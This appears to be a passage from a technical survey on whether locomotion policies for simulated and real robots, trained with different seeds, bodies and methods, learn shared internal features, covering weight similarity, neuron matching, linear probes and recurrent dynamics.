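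The contrast between SmolVLA and ACT is weaker than the individual tests suggest. Cowling also compared the spread between trained networks, over all amounts of data, with the spread that independent coin flips would produce. The ratio was 1.6 for SmolVLA (p = 0.06), 1.4 for ACT (p = 0.16) and 1.3 for π0.5. Only Diffusion Policy stood out, with a ratio of 3.0 (p = 0.02). With 100 demonstrations, one of its two seeds succeeded in six of ten trials and the other never succeeded, even when retested.

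Ten attempts also give a noisy score. When Cowling tested the same network twice, the two scores differed by 2 out of 10 on average, so the test could easily have missed real differences between ACT's seeds.

The recordings give stronger evidence about SmolVLA than its success counts do. With 200 demonstrations, the seeds differed clearly in how often the arm failed to start (p = 0.001), but not in how often they succeeded once it started (p = 0.75). The pattern was less clear at 50 demonstrations, where one seed started nine times but succeeded only three times. All the SmolVLA seeds began from the same pretrained weights, so any real differences between them must have come from the order of the training examples and the noise in training.

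According to Cowling, the policies fail to start because the arm stays still for a median of 2.8 seconds at the beginning of the demonstrations. Cutting this idle period reduced Diffusion Policy's failures to start from 106 of 110 attempts to 15 of 150. He did not try the same cut on SmolVLA, but he suggests that the seed mainly affects how strongly each SmolVLA network learns to stay still.

### What narrows the spread

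Engineers can make seeds agree more closely by specifying more of the behaviour. The most direct way is to reward the policy for following a reference motion. *GenLoco* (2022), a system for training quadruped controllers, gives 60% of the reward's weight to matching a target pose at every time step:

pose reward = exp(−5 × sum of squared joint errors)

The sum runs over twelve joints. If every joint is 0.1 radians (about six degrees) from its target, the pose reward falls from 1 to 0.55. At 0.3 radians it is below 0.005, so a policy with a different gait would get almost no reward from this term. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) similarly used a separate reference trajectory for each gait the quadruped learned.

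A reward can also specify the timing of the feet without specifying the exact pose. *Bridge the Gap* (2025), a study of quadrupeds on an oscillating bridge, produced a trot, a pace or a bound by changing one symmetry term in the reward. It trained one policy for each combination of gait and training condition, so it shows that designers can select a gait this way, but not how reliably other seeds would produce the chosen gait.

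Zhang and colleagues used a looser constraint. They gave each leg an oscillator, a number that cycles like the hand of a clock, and rewarded the policies for keeping each foot on the ground during half of its cycle. When the policies could also observe the oscillators, each leg carried close to a quarter of the body's weight on average, and the two- and three-legged gaits largely disappeared.

Other parts of the training set-up narrow the choice without mentioning gait:

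- **The cost of energy.** In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), a quadruped walked at 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9 and bounced at 1.5. Training on perfectly flat ground sometimes produced tilted, unstable gaits instead.
- **The rule for ending an episode.** Most humanoid tasks restart when the robot falls. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment by Batra and colleagues in which removing this rule led a humanoid to drop to the ground and propel itself with its hips.
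- **The form of the actions.** In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), one policy performs eleven gaits under essentially the same reward. Linked oscillators between the policy and the joints determine which gait the robot uses.

These constraints make policies easier to compare, but they also weaken the evidence for universality. If every policy follows one recorded motion, features that recur across seeds may reflect the recording rather than what walking requires.

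### Why equal reward does not show equal behaviour

Very different movements can earn the same return. The standard simulated humanoid earns 5 points for every time step in which it does not fall, so, as Mania and colleagues point out, it can collect almost 5,000 points in 1,000 steps by standing still. Some earlier studies counted a return of 2,500 as success, which the humanoid could exceed without moving.

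Henderson and colleagues give a similar example from Swimmer, a simulated chain of links in fluid. A policy that curls up and flails earns about 130 points, more than the 107 that PPO, a widely used algorithm, averaged on the task. The learning curve of such a run would rise and level off as if the policy had learned to swim.

Policies that perform the task well can also differ. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations*, Wang, Bianco and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated sprinter with 136 muscles. The reward is forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright, minus a penalty for straining the joints. Arm motion affects the reward only through speed, balance and joint strain, so two policies could in principle earn about the same reward with the same leg motion but different arm swings.

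### Matching behaviour before comparing features

Suppose two cheetah policies are trained from different seeds. One runs upright, the other slides on its back, and only the first has a feature for body height. The seeds may have led to different ways of representing the same skill, or to different skills, one of which has little use for body height. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to match the policies' behaviour before comparing their features.

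For walking robots, the timing of the feet is a good place to start. Zhang and colleagues describe a quadruped's gait by how long after the right front foot each other foot lands, as a fraction of the full cycle expressed as an angle. The ideal symmetric gaits have these values:

| Gait | Left front | Right hind | Left hind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | π | π | 0 |
| Pace | π | 0 | π |
| Bound | 0 | π | π |
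| Pronk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher can run every policy from the same range of starting positions, assign each run to the nearest gait, and compare features between runs with the same gait. Each policy needs more than one run because its gait can vary with the starting conditions. When Zhang and colleagues started one policy 500 times with different oscillator settings, it settled mostly into trotting in some runs and pronking in others.

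Foot timing also leaves out much of the behaviour. Two trotting robots may differ in speed, body height or step length, and two simulated sprinters could move their legs the same way but swing their arms differently. Comparing the sprinters' leg features would then be fair, but a difference in their arm features could come from the different arm swings.

Matching seeds by gait narrows the claim a study can support. If 60 of 100 seeds learn to trot and all 60 share a feature, the feature is common to trotting policies, but the other 40 may lack it. A study should report how many seeds produced each gait and how similar the features are within and between gaits.

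Matching can also make some similarity inevitable. In many policies, the actions are a linear readout of the last hidden layer. If two such policies produce the same actions in the same situations, a probe can recover those actions from both last layers, even if the policies computed them differently. Similarities between matched policies are therefore informative only if the shared observations and actions do not already explain them.

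## Weights compared across seeds, motions and training methods

Cheng and colleagues held the motion fixed and varied the seed across hundreds of training runs for the Unitree G1 humanoid, which has 29 powered joints. They needed many trained policies to train a diffusion model that generates the weights of new policies from random noise. They also looked for common structure in the weights.

The study used reinforcement learning to train 750 policies for each of three motions: walking at a commanded velocity, dancing and a spin kick. It kept eight late snapshots from each run, which gave 6,000 networks per motion from only 750 independent runs. Each policy has two hidden layers of 128 neurons and an output layer that sets a target for every joint. The walking policies receive 99 inputs. The dancing and kicking policies receive 154, mainly because they also observe the reference motion they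 have to follow.

### Which joints have the largest weights

The analysis focuses on the first layer, where each weight connects a known input, such as the angle of the left knee, to one hidden neuron. For each joint, Cheng and colleagues averaged the absolute values of these weights over the 128 neurons and 50 seeds. The waist and the two hip-pitch joints, which swing the legs forwards and backwards, had the largest weights, followed by the other leg joints and then the arms. After rescaling, this profile was nearly the same for all three motions. Cheng and colleagues call it a "kinematic prior" and suggest that it represents knowledge of the robot's body rather than of any one motion.

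Weight sizes are comparable only if the inputs vary by similar amounts. A weight of 0.1 on an input that ranges over 10 units has as much effect as a weight of 10 on an input that ranges over 0.1. Cheng and colleagues therefore rescaled the inputs for this analysis. The 750 runs per motion did not use rescaled inputs, so the joint profile appears to come from a separate set of runs.

Training probably produced the profile, because random initial weights normally have the same average size for every input. But the robot's body may not be the only cause. All three motions require the robot to balance on its feet, which relies heavily on the hips and waist. Policies for crawling, or for using the arms while seated, would help to separate the effect of the body from the effect of balancing.

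On a quadruped, the most important joints did change with the gait. Yu, Yang and colleagues estimated how strongly each of 64 sensor readings influenced the actions in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023). Joint positions, the direction of gravity and the body's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80% of the influence in trotting, bounding and recovering from a fall. This partly agrees with the G1 result, where joint positions and gravity had larger weights than the previous action and the command. But the rear hip-pitch joints were especially important in trotting, while in bounding the front knees mattered more than the rear knees because the front knees absorb the landings.

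The two studies used different robots and different measures, and either difference could explain why they disagree about joints. Yu and colleagues measured influence through the whole network, while the size of first-layer weights doesn't account for later layers. Those layers may give little weight to a neuron that responds strongly to the waist.

### Agreement between seeds and between motions

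An average over 50 seeds can hide differences between individual networks, so Cheng and colleagues also compared networks in pairs. They applied CKA, the similarity score that ignores rotations, to weights instead of activations. All three motions share 58 inputs, which are the position and velocity of each joint. In each network, the weights from these inputs to the hidden layer form a table with 58 rows, one per input, and 128 columns, one per neuron. The score is high if inputs that have similar rows in one network also have similar rows in the other.

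This comparison has a mathematical link to activations. Let W be the table of weights, and let x and x′ be two observations. Leaving aside biases and the other inputs, the first layer computes Wᵀx and Wᵀx′ before applying its nonlinear function. The similarity of these two results, measured by their inner product, is

(Wᵀx)ᵀ(Wᵀx′) = xᵀWWᵀx′

CKA compares the matrix WWᵀ between networks, after centring. If two networks have the same WWᵀ, the geometry of situations is the same in both before the nonlinear function is applied. The nonlinear function can then change that geometry, and the comparison omits 41 of the walking policy's inputs and 96 of the other policies' inputs. A high score is therefore indirect evidence that the networks' activations are similar.

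The scores were as follows:

| Networks compared | CKA | Rescaled from a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same motion, different seeds | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Different motions | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.38 to 0.64 |
| Two sets of random initial weights | about 0.5 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues report the CKA scores but not the rescaled values, which are calculated by subtracting 0.5 from each score and dividing the result by 0.5. A rescaled value of 0 means the weights are no more similar than random weights, and 1 means they are identical up to rotation and overall size.

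Random networks score well above zero because, with 128 neurons, the weights of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular in every network. For independent random weights, this baseline is about p/(n + p) for a table with n rows and p columns, which gives 0.5 for a square table and 0.69 for one with 58 rows and 128 columns. Rescaled against a baseline of 0.69, the scores would be 0.74 to 0.81 between seeds and 0 to 0.42 between motions.

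Training can lower the baseline again by concentrating the weights in fewer directions. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) gives the average CKA that results from randomly shuffling the rows of one table:

√(PR(X) × PR(Y)) / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions over which a table's variation is spread. If PR were 20 for two G1 policies, the chance score would be 20/57, or 0.35. Researchers could measure the chance score directly by shuffling the joint labels of one network and recomputing CKA. Policies trained with different seeds are strongly similar under any of these baselines, but how much policies trained on different motions have in common depends on which baseline is right.

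The comparison between motions also reflects differences other than the motion itself. Walking policies take different inputs from the others and are rewarded for matching a velocity rather than a recorded movement. The dancing and spin-kick policies share their inputs, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the motion.

### Matching hidden neurons

Although seeds of one motion have similar first-layer geometry, their neurons do not correspond one to one. The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so a researcher has to look for the best correspondence before concluding that there is none. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, describe the symmetry behind this. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons of a layer, these replacements leave the network's output unchanged:

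W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

Here W₁ and b₁ are the layer's incoming weights and biases, and W₂ is its outgoing weights. A G1 policy has two layers of 128 neurons, so it has (128!)², or about 10⁴³¹, equivalent orderings. Common training algorithms don't favor any of them, as *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) explains. Neuron 17 in one seed is therefore no more likely to resemble neuron 17 in another seed than to resemble any other neuron there.

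Researchers can match neurons between two networks by their activations or by their weights. To match by activations, they show both networks the same inputs and choose the pairing with the greatest total similarity. To match by weights, *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) combines each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into a signature and pairs the neurons whose signatures are closest. Matching by weights needs no state bank, but Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best match across several layers at once is intractable in general. Their method improves the matching one layer at a time until it stops changing.

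Cheng and colleagues found that the 128 first-layer weight vectors were not equivalent up to reordering. This test is strict, so some neurons may still have close counterparts. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) found neurons with and without close counterparts in four image networks trained from different seeds. The correlation between a first-layer neuron and its best match in another network ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. Groups of neurons in different networks often spanned the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it differently. The G1 policies' high CKA and unmatched neurons fit this pattern.

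### Does the training method matter?

Cheng and colleagues also argue that the kinematic prior does not depend on how the policy learned. For each motion, they recorded observations and actions from 50 policies trained by reinforcement learning (about a million pairs for walking). They then trained 50 new networks to imitate those actions. The new networks succeeded in more than 99% of simulated trials, and their average joint profiles were nearly the same as the originals'.

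This is weak evidence that the profile doesn't depend on the training method, because each copy learned from a policy that already had the profile. If the original policy's actions respond strongly to the waist, an accurate copy's actions must too. Large first-layer weights are a natural way to achieve this, whichever algorithm sets them.

Each copy started from the same initial weights as its original, which could also make individual copies resemble their originals. This matters less for the average profile, because random initial weights would leave it flat. A better test would train networks from new initial weights to imitate human operators or a hand-designed controller.

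Despite their similar profiles, the originals and copies had quite different weights. The originals' weights tended to be larger, and interpolating between the two networks failed. Interpolation means constructing a new network with weights

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_original + λθ_copy

for values of λ between 0 and 1. None of the resulting networks could complete the motion. A common starting point often makes interpolation easier. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned from one pretrained network interpolate much better than independently trained ones. The G1 pairs shared only random initial weights, however, which is a much weaker link than a pretrained network.

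Two networks can compute in the same way even when interpolation between their weights fails. For example, suppose one policy's first neuron has weight 1 on body tilt and its second has weight −1, while another policy has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Both policies respond to tilt, but in the network halfway between them, both neurons have weight 0 and tilt has no effect. Ainsworth and colleagues showed that some independently trained image networks could be averaged without any increase in error once their neurons had been matched. The G1 result would be more informative if the policies' neurons were matched first.

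Balancing is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. When Cheng and colleagues added random noise equal to 5% of the weights' usual spread, the dancing policies still succeeded in 99% of trials, but with 10% noise they succeeded in 63%. So even if two policies have fairly similar weights, a network with weights between theirs could fail.

The diffusion model's generated policies give little evidence of what distant training runs have in common, because each was a close neighbour of an individual run. They succeeded in 94% to 99% of trials on average, but each differed from the nearest training network by an amount equivalent to only 8% to 11% noise. Adding real noise of that size reduced success to between 78% and 91%, so the model had learned something about which changes preserve performance. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025) found that several earlier generators had mostly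 produced near-copies of their training networks.

Outside robotics, a more independent comparison found that the training method did matter. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained networks with the same hidden layers to solve a maze, using either DQN or PPO. DQN learns to predict the future reward of each action, while PPO, which also trained the G1 policies, adjusts action probabilities directly. Both solved the maze, but DQN's activations were similar for positions equivalent under the maze's symmetry, while PPO's were similar for positions that required the same action.

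The algorithms also collect data in different ways, so Halvagal and colleagues tested a third, SARSA, which predicts reward like DQN but learns from its current behaviour like PPO. It produced the same pattern as DQN, so the learning objective was probably responsible. The pattern also appeared, less strongly, in a pole-balancing task and the video game Pong. The G1 experiment did not test the contrast between predicting rewards and choosing actions that divided the maze networks, because both of its methods trained networks to output joint targets.

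Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed mainly the first layer, a few motions and one robot. They also analyzed weights, so their results don't show which features the later layers compute from the joint readings.

### A stable group of neurons in one controller

Another way to look for knowledge of the body is to retrain a single policy on different behaviours and see what stays the same. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained a simulated quadruped to walk, turn in place and hop in a repeating cycle, carrying the policy's weights over from each phase to the next. They repeated the experiment with a six-legged robot and with a robot arm trained on manipulation tasks.

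After each phase, they ran the policy on a fixed set of reference states and grouped neurons with similar activity. They then matched neurons one to one between successive phases and scored how much each had changed. The largest group, which they call the "self", changed least. Across 916 switches of behaviour in ten quadruped runs, its neurons changed by an average of 16.9 percentage points less than the others. Policies that only learned to walk showed a much weaker separation between the self and the other neurons.

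Part of this gap may be due to the method. Neurons in a large group resemble one another, so each has many candidates in the next phase and can be matched closely even if the original neuron has changed. The walk-only policies don't rule this out, because their largest groups were much smaller.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues also tested whether the stable group was useful. While the policy learned a new behaviour, freezing this group's incoming weights did less harm than freezing those of the same number of other neurons, and resetting the group did more harm than resetting others. Both effects were in the expected direction but small, with median differences of 1.6% and 0.6% on their measure.

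Stability within one network does not establish universality. A neuron can survive from walking to hopping because the policy inherited its weights and learning to hop didn't require changing them, but separately trained policies don't inherit weights from each other. The study repeated its analysis with several seeds and three robots but never matched neurons between seeds or between robots. It therefore shows that a stable group tends to form, but not that the groups contain the same features. Groups from two seeds could both count as a "self" even if one tracked body tilt and the other joint speed.

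Stability also does not show that the group represents the body, because the quadruped's three behaviours share the same sensors, floor and gravity as well as the same body. Researchers could isolate the body's effect by keeping the behaviour fixed and changing leg length.

Researchers could use the same networks to test universality by giving all ten quadruped policies one set of reference states, matching neurons between seeds, and checking whether the stable groups are more alike than the remaining neurons. There is some reason to expect more agreement after training on several behaviours. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), a study outside robotics, networks trained on more tasks had more similar representations across seeds. But those networks learned their tasks jointly, whereas the quadruped learned one behaviour at a time and could overwrite what it had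 learned earlier.

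## Physical variables that can be decoded from locomotion policies

Researchers use linear probes to find out which quantities a policy's later layers compute. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a layer's activations can predict a known variable.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a policy represents forward speed, which its sensors do not measure. The procedure has four steps:

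1. Run the policy in simulation and record, at every time step, the activations h of one layer and the true speed y.
2. Set some episodes aside for testing.
3. On the other episodes, find the weights w and constant b that minimise Σ(y − wᵀh − b)² + λ‖w‖². The second term penalises large weights, and the method is called ridge regression. The policy itself does not change.
4. Predict the speed in the test episodes and compute R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average speed in those episodes.

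An R² of 0.76 means the probe's typical error is about half the spread of the speeds, since √(1 − 0.76) is 0.49. R² is negative if the probe does worse than always guessing the average.

The test set should consist of whole episodes because neighbouring time steps are almost identical. Lee and Yu (2026), in *PRISM*, instead split short time windows at random, so windows from one walk could end up in both the training and test sets. They note that this does not test whether a probe works on new trajectories.

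R² also depends on how much the variable varies. A probe with a typical error of 0.1 metres per second has an R² of 0.75 if the standard deviation of speed is 0.2 metres per second, and 0.94 if it is 0.4. Two robots' policies can therefore have different R² values even if they represent speed equally accurately.

A high score means little without three controls:

- **Shuffled labels.** The researcher pairs the activations from one episode with the speeds from another and fits the probe again. A score well above zero reveals a flaw in the test, such as every episode speeding up on the same schedule.
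- **Raw inputs.** The researcher fits the same probe to the policy's observations. A robot that obeys its commands moves at nearly the commanded speed, so a probe could score well just by reading the command. For a recurrent policy, this control should include past observations.
- **An untrained network.** As with similarity scores, the researcher repeats the test on a network with the same design and random weights.

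### The same probes on a humanoid and a quadruped

Pan and colleagues made the most direct comparison across bodies. They trained one policy for a humanoid and another for the Unitree Go1, a small quadruped, to climb stairs without cameras. In each policy, a recurrent layer feeds a shared layer, followed by two hidden layers and the action. They froze the policies and fitted ridge probes to the last three layers before the action, using separate simulated environments for fitting and testing.

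They probed for two versions of each variable. The true version came from the simulator. The reconstructed version came from a decoder, an extra network that learned during training to predict the robot's next state and the surrounding terrain from the shared layer. The humanoid's last hidden layer gave these R² scores:

| Variable | True value | Decoder's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Previous action | 0.97 | 1.00 |
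| Linear velocity of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Forward slope of the ground | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Terrain height at 54 points | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Angular velocity of the body | 0.46 | 0.59 |

Results on the Go1 were broadly similar. Projected gravity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, scored 0.85 on the Go1 and 0.69 on the humanoid. The decoder's estimate of terrain height scored 0.72 on the Go1 and 0.92 on the humanoid. Forward slope was the most decodable single measure of terrain on both robots. The true position of step edges scored below zero on the Go1.

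Pan and colleagues suggest that the Go1 policy organises terrain information more around body tilt, while the humanoid policy represents the ground more explicitly. The scores are weak evidence for this. Each robot had only one policy, so the differences could come from the random seed. A humanoid that stays upright also has less variation in tilt for a probe to predict.

The decoder computes its estimates from the shared layer, so a score of 0.92 for them means that the last hidden layer preserves what the shared layer contained, whether or not it was correct. The score of 0.54 for the true heights better measures how much information the policy has about the ground. The perfect score for the previous action was almost inevitable. The decoder predicts the next time step, when the "previous action" will be the policy's current action, which the last hidden layer directly determines.

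The terrain estimates show that the humanoid's policy gathers information through contact. When its left foot first hit a stair, the decoder's estimate of the forward slope rose to 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. After further contacts the estimate overshot to more than 0.5, and it approached the true value once the foot was standing on the first step, about a second after the collision. The policy had no direct measurement of the stairs, so this information had to come from the motion of the joints and body.

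### Supplied, requested and discovered variables

The variables that probes recover fall into three groups:

- A **supplied** variable is among the policy's inputs, or follows from them by a simple calculation.
- A **requested** variable is one that the designers trained the network to represent, through an objective other than the task reward.
- A **discovered** variable is neither, so the network had to work it out while learning the task.

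Both of Pan and colleagues' policies receive projected gravity, angular velocity, joint positions and velocities, the previous action and a two-number gait phase signal, so finding any of these in both networks is unsurprising. Linear velocity and terrain height are not inputs, but the decoder was trained to predict both, and the slope of the ground can be calculated from the terrain heights. The inputs and training objective therefore partly explain why the same variables appear in both robots' policies, and no variable in the table above clearly emerged independently of them.

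Pan and colleagues also trained policies without this objective, and compared them with the SleepWalking policy on the humanoid:

| Policy | Observes terrain | Extra training objective | Highest average terrain level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with height map | Yes | None | 5.89 |
| SleepWalking | No | Reconstruct state and terrain | 5.54 |
| DWAQ | No | Estimate velocity, predict next observation | 4.82 |
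| Transformer | No | None | 4.49 |
| Feed-forward network | No | None | 4.15 |

Pan and colleagues also retrained the SleepWalking network on reward alone. It earned less reward, reached easier terrain and followed speed commands less accurately than the full version. They compared these policies only on performance and did not probe them. Probing the reward-only network would be an easy way to find out whether it lacked information about the terrain or contained a less accurate version. They also report none of the three controls, so it is unclear how much of each score came from training.

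*Toward Understanding Key Estimation in Learning Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) suggests that explicitly training a policy to estimate a variable can make a large difference. The researchers trained policies for the Wukong-IV humanoid with different sets of estimated variables, repeating each version six times. The four versions that had to estimate linear velocity had speed errors of 0.22 to 0.23 metres per second in simulation. A version that learned a 16-number code, with no named variables to estimate, had an error of 0.43. On real stairs, it succeeded in 25% of trials, compared with 70% to 80% for the versions that estimated velocity. Reward alone apparently did not lead the network to estimate speed as accurately or use the estimate as well.

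Lee and Yu come closer to testing for discovery. They probed two policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid, an ordinary feed-forward network and one whose first layer also multiplies learned combinations of the inputs. The targets were totals over the next five time steps, and the networks neither received them nor trained to predict them. The correlations between predicted and true values were similar in the two designs:

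| Target | Ordinary network | Network with products |
|---|---|---|
| Contact impulse | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Joint power | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Contact work | 0.76 | 0.78 |

This is some evidence that the same variables can be decoded from different network designs on one robot, even though the networks were not asked to compute them. But joint power is torque multiplied by joint velocity, and the policy receives the joint velocities and most of what determines the torques. Joint power might therefore be partly decodable even from a random network, particularly if its first layer multiplies inputs, so probing untrained networks for comparison is essential. The probes were also applied to different layers, the last hidden layer of the ordinary network (128 neurons) and an earlier layer of the other (256 neurons).

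Training can encourage a policy to encode a variable without making that variable an explicit target. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) describes a policy that received only measurements of its own body and movement. After training, a separate decoder recovered foot contacts, terrain shape and external pushes from an intermediate layer, but the policy had learned from a teacher that could observe such information directly. Two policies trained this way may therefore share such a feature because their teachers were similar.

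### Phases of the stride

A walking robot's stride has phases, such as stance, when a foot supports the body, and swing, when the foot moves forward. Two studies from 2026 report phase structure in simulated walkers, but both grouped the robots' movements rather than the networks' activations.

*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) recorded 5,000 time steps from one HalfCheetah policy. It reduced each 17-number state to a point on a two-dimensional map and grouped nearby points into ten clusters, which the robot visited in a roughly repeating order. A follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026), added the current action and the next state and action to each data point, and found about ten phases for Ant, eight for HalfCheetah and twelve for Walker2D.

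The first paper concludes that the policy learns an internal phase structure. The clusters in its data do not establish this, because a recording of any rhythmic movement would show such clusters, even that of a wind-up toy, which has no network.

The follow-up also scores how regularly one phase leads to the next. For each phase, it multiplies the fraction of time steps that leave the phase by the fraction that go to the most common next phase. The average was 0.85 for HalfCheetah, 0.46 for Ant and 0.02 for Walker2D. These scores are weak evidence of which robot has the more regular gait, because the score also falls as phases get longer. If every phase lasts m time steps and always leads to the same next phase, the score is 1/m², so a perfectly regular cycle of seven-step phases would also score 0.02.

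Jia, Roche and How (2026), in *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, broke the hidden activations of a quadruped policy into oscillating patterns. The leading patterns had frequencies close to that of the feet rising and falling, or to twice that frequency. This shows that the rhythm is present inside the network, but the joint readings already oscillate at the pace of the stride, so even an untrained network would respond to them rhythmically. It would be more informative to show that the network can sustain the rhythm without rhythmic inputs, as a recurrent network with a limit cycle can.

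### Sensitivity over the gait cycle

Instead of decoding a variable, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, measured how a policy's actions respond to small changes in its inputs. For Boston Dynamics' quadruped Spot, these responses form a matrix with 12 rows, one per action, and 48 columns, one per input. Its effective rank estimates how many independent kinds of response it contains:

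effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Each pᵢ is one of the matrix's singular values divided by the sum of them all. The singular values measure the strength of each independent response. Three equally strong responses give an effective rank of 3, while responses with strengths 8, 1 and 1 give 1.9.

Tommaselli and colleagues compared ordinary feed-forward networks with SimBa, a design that adds normalisation and connections that skip layers. They trained three sizes of each design with five seeds per size. They then averaged the response matrices over states with at most one foot on the ground ("swing") and over states with at least three ("stance"):

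| Measure | SimBa | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank over all states | 9.77 | 9.85 |
| Swing minus stance | 1.36 | 0.11 |

All 15 SimBa policies had a larger difference between swing and stance than any of the 15 ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the pattern recurs across seeds and depends on network design, even when the body and task stay the same.

However, the result depends on how the researcher scales the inputs. The main analysis scales each input by its usual variation. In the sensors' original units, the differences were 0.30 and −0.08, and the gap between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The result also depends on training, since ordinary networks developed a larger rank in swing too when Tommaselli and colleagues doubled the number of passes over each batch of data.

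They also measured the effective rank of the activations in the last hidden layer on three robots. On flat ground, it was higher in SimBa policies than in ordinary networks, by about 22 dimensions on Spot, 17 on the quadruped ANYmal-D and 24 on the H1 humanoid. But on rough ground, the H1's SimBa policies had ranks of 26 to 43, compared with 42 to 47 for the ordinary networks.

Effective rank gives the number of responses or dimensions but doesn't identify them. Two policies could both have a rank of ten even if one responds mainly to body tilt and the other mainly to joint speeds. The study therefore shows that a property of the networks recurs, but not that any particular feature does.

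### From decodable to used

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* treats successful decoding as a strong sign that the policy uses the information to make decisions, but a policy can contain a variable without using it. Pan and colleagues emphasise that terrain information persists through two hidden layers that the reconstruction objective did not directly train. This is some evidence that the policy uses the information, but wide layers with random weights would probably preserve much of it too.

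A better test is to remove the variable's direction and see whether the robot walks differently. If w is the probe's weight vector and h̄ is the layer's average activation, the researcher replaces h at every time step with

h′ = h − w wᵀ(h − h̄) / ‖w‖²

This fixes the activation along w at its average and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. The researcher then needs to:

1. Fit a new probe to the edited activations. If it still recovers the variable, the network holds another copy, and the researcher has to remove that direction as well.
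2. Remove other directions with similar variance, to check that the damage does not come from disturbing the network in general.
3. Look for the specific change that the variable's supposed role predicts. Removing terrain slope should cause more trouble on stairs than on flat ground.

Shifting the activation along w gives a more specific prediction. If a policy uses its speed estimate to follow a commanded speed, raising the estimate above the true speed should slow the robot down.

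Existing studies contain parts of this test. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) divides the state of a model that predicts the movements of the one-legged Hopper into four groups of dimensions and probes each for changes in posture. It then fixes one group at a time at its average and measures the reward the robot earns. This design fits the purpose well, although the network is a predictive model for planning actions rather than a policy. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) resets a walking policy's memory to zero before every action. This tests whether the policy needs its memory, but not which variable in that memory it needs.

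Lee and Yu removed single products from the G1 policy that multiplies its inputs. Removing one that mainly combined the left hip's velocity at successive moments changed the joint targets by an average of 0.057 radians, measured as a distance across all 12 joints. They did not remove the directions that their probes had found for contact or power, and they measured the policy's actions on saved observations rather than the resulting walk.

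### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether policies trained separately on different bodies learn the same variables. An experiment could test this by training policies from 20 random seeds on each of three robots, such as the Go1, ANYmal-D and H1. All the policies would have the same recurrent design and learn from an ordinary reward for following speed commands, without a decoder, teacher, gait clock or prescribed contact schedule.

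The probes would target quantities that exist on every body but that no policy observes: forward speed, ground slope, total force on the feet as a fraction of body weight, and time until the next footfall. Random pushes would make the robot's speed differ from the commanded speed, so that a probe could not predict speed from the command alone. Each target would need a similar spread of values on every robot for the R² scores to be comparable.

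For every seed, the researchers would report the trained network's decoding score alongside the scores for the controls (shuffled labels, past observations and an untrained network). They would then remove each decodable direction and measure the effect on walking. If ground slope scored higher than the controls in nearly every seed on all three bodies, and removing it consistently made the robots stumble on slopes, that would be strong evidence that slope is a shared, discovered variable. If both results held only on the quadrupeds, the body would be a likely reason. Training all 60 policies would take about a week on one workstation if they trained as fast as Pan and colleagues' humanoid policy.

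## Oscillations and fixed points in recurrent policies

Two recurrent policies can produce the same gait with different internal dynamics. One may sustain a rhythm on its own, while the other only responds to the legs' movement. Researchers compare these dynamics by looking for fixed points, where the internal state stays constant, and limit cycles, closed loops that nearby states return to.

### Finding and classifying fixed points

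Let h be the network's internal state, x its input and F its update rule, so that the next state is F(h, x). A fixed point h* satisfies h* = F(h*, x). Changing the input can move a fixed point or remove it, so the researcher holds x constant and searches for states that minimise

q(h) = ½‖h − F(h, x)‖²

Each search ends at a minimum near its starting state, so researchers run many searches. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started from 10,000 states that its networks had visited while processing text. A minimum where q is zero is a fixed point. If q is small but not zero, the state drifts slowly, and over a short task such a "slow point" can serve much the same purpose as a fixed point.

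To classify a fixed point, the researcher asks what happens to a state slightly away from it. Close to h*, the update is approximately linear:

F(h, x) − h* ≈ J(h − h*)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each neuron's next value with respect to each neuron's present value. Its eigenvalues μ describe how deviations change at each step:

- If every |μ| is below 1, all small deviations shrink and the fixed point is an attractor.
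- If some |μ| are above 1 and others below, the point is a saddle. States approach it from some directions and leave along others.
- If μ is a complex number, the deviation rotates as it grows or shrinks. At N updates per second, it rotates N|arg μ|/2π times per second.

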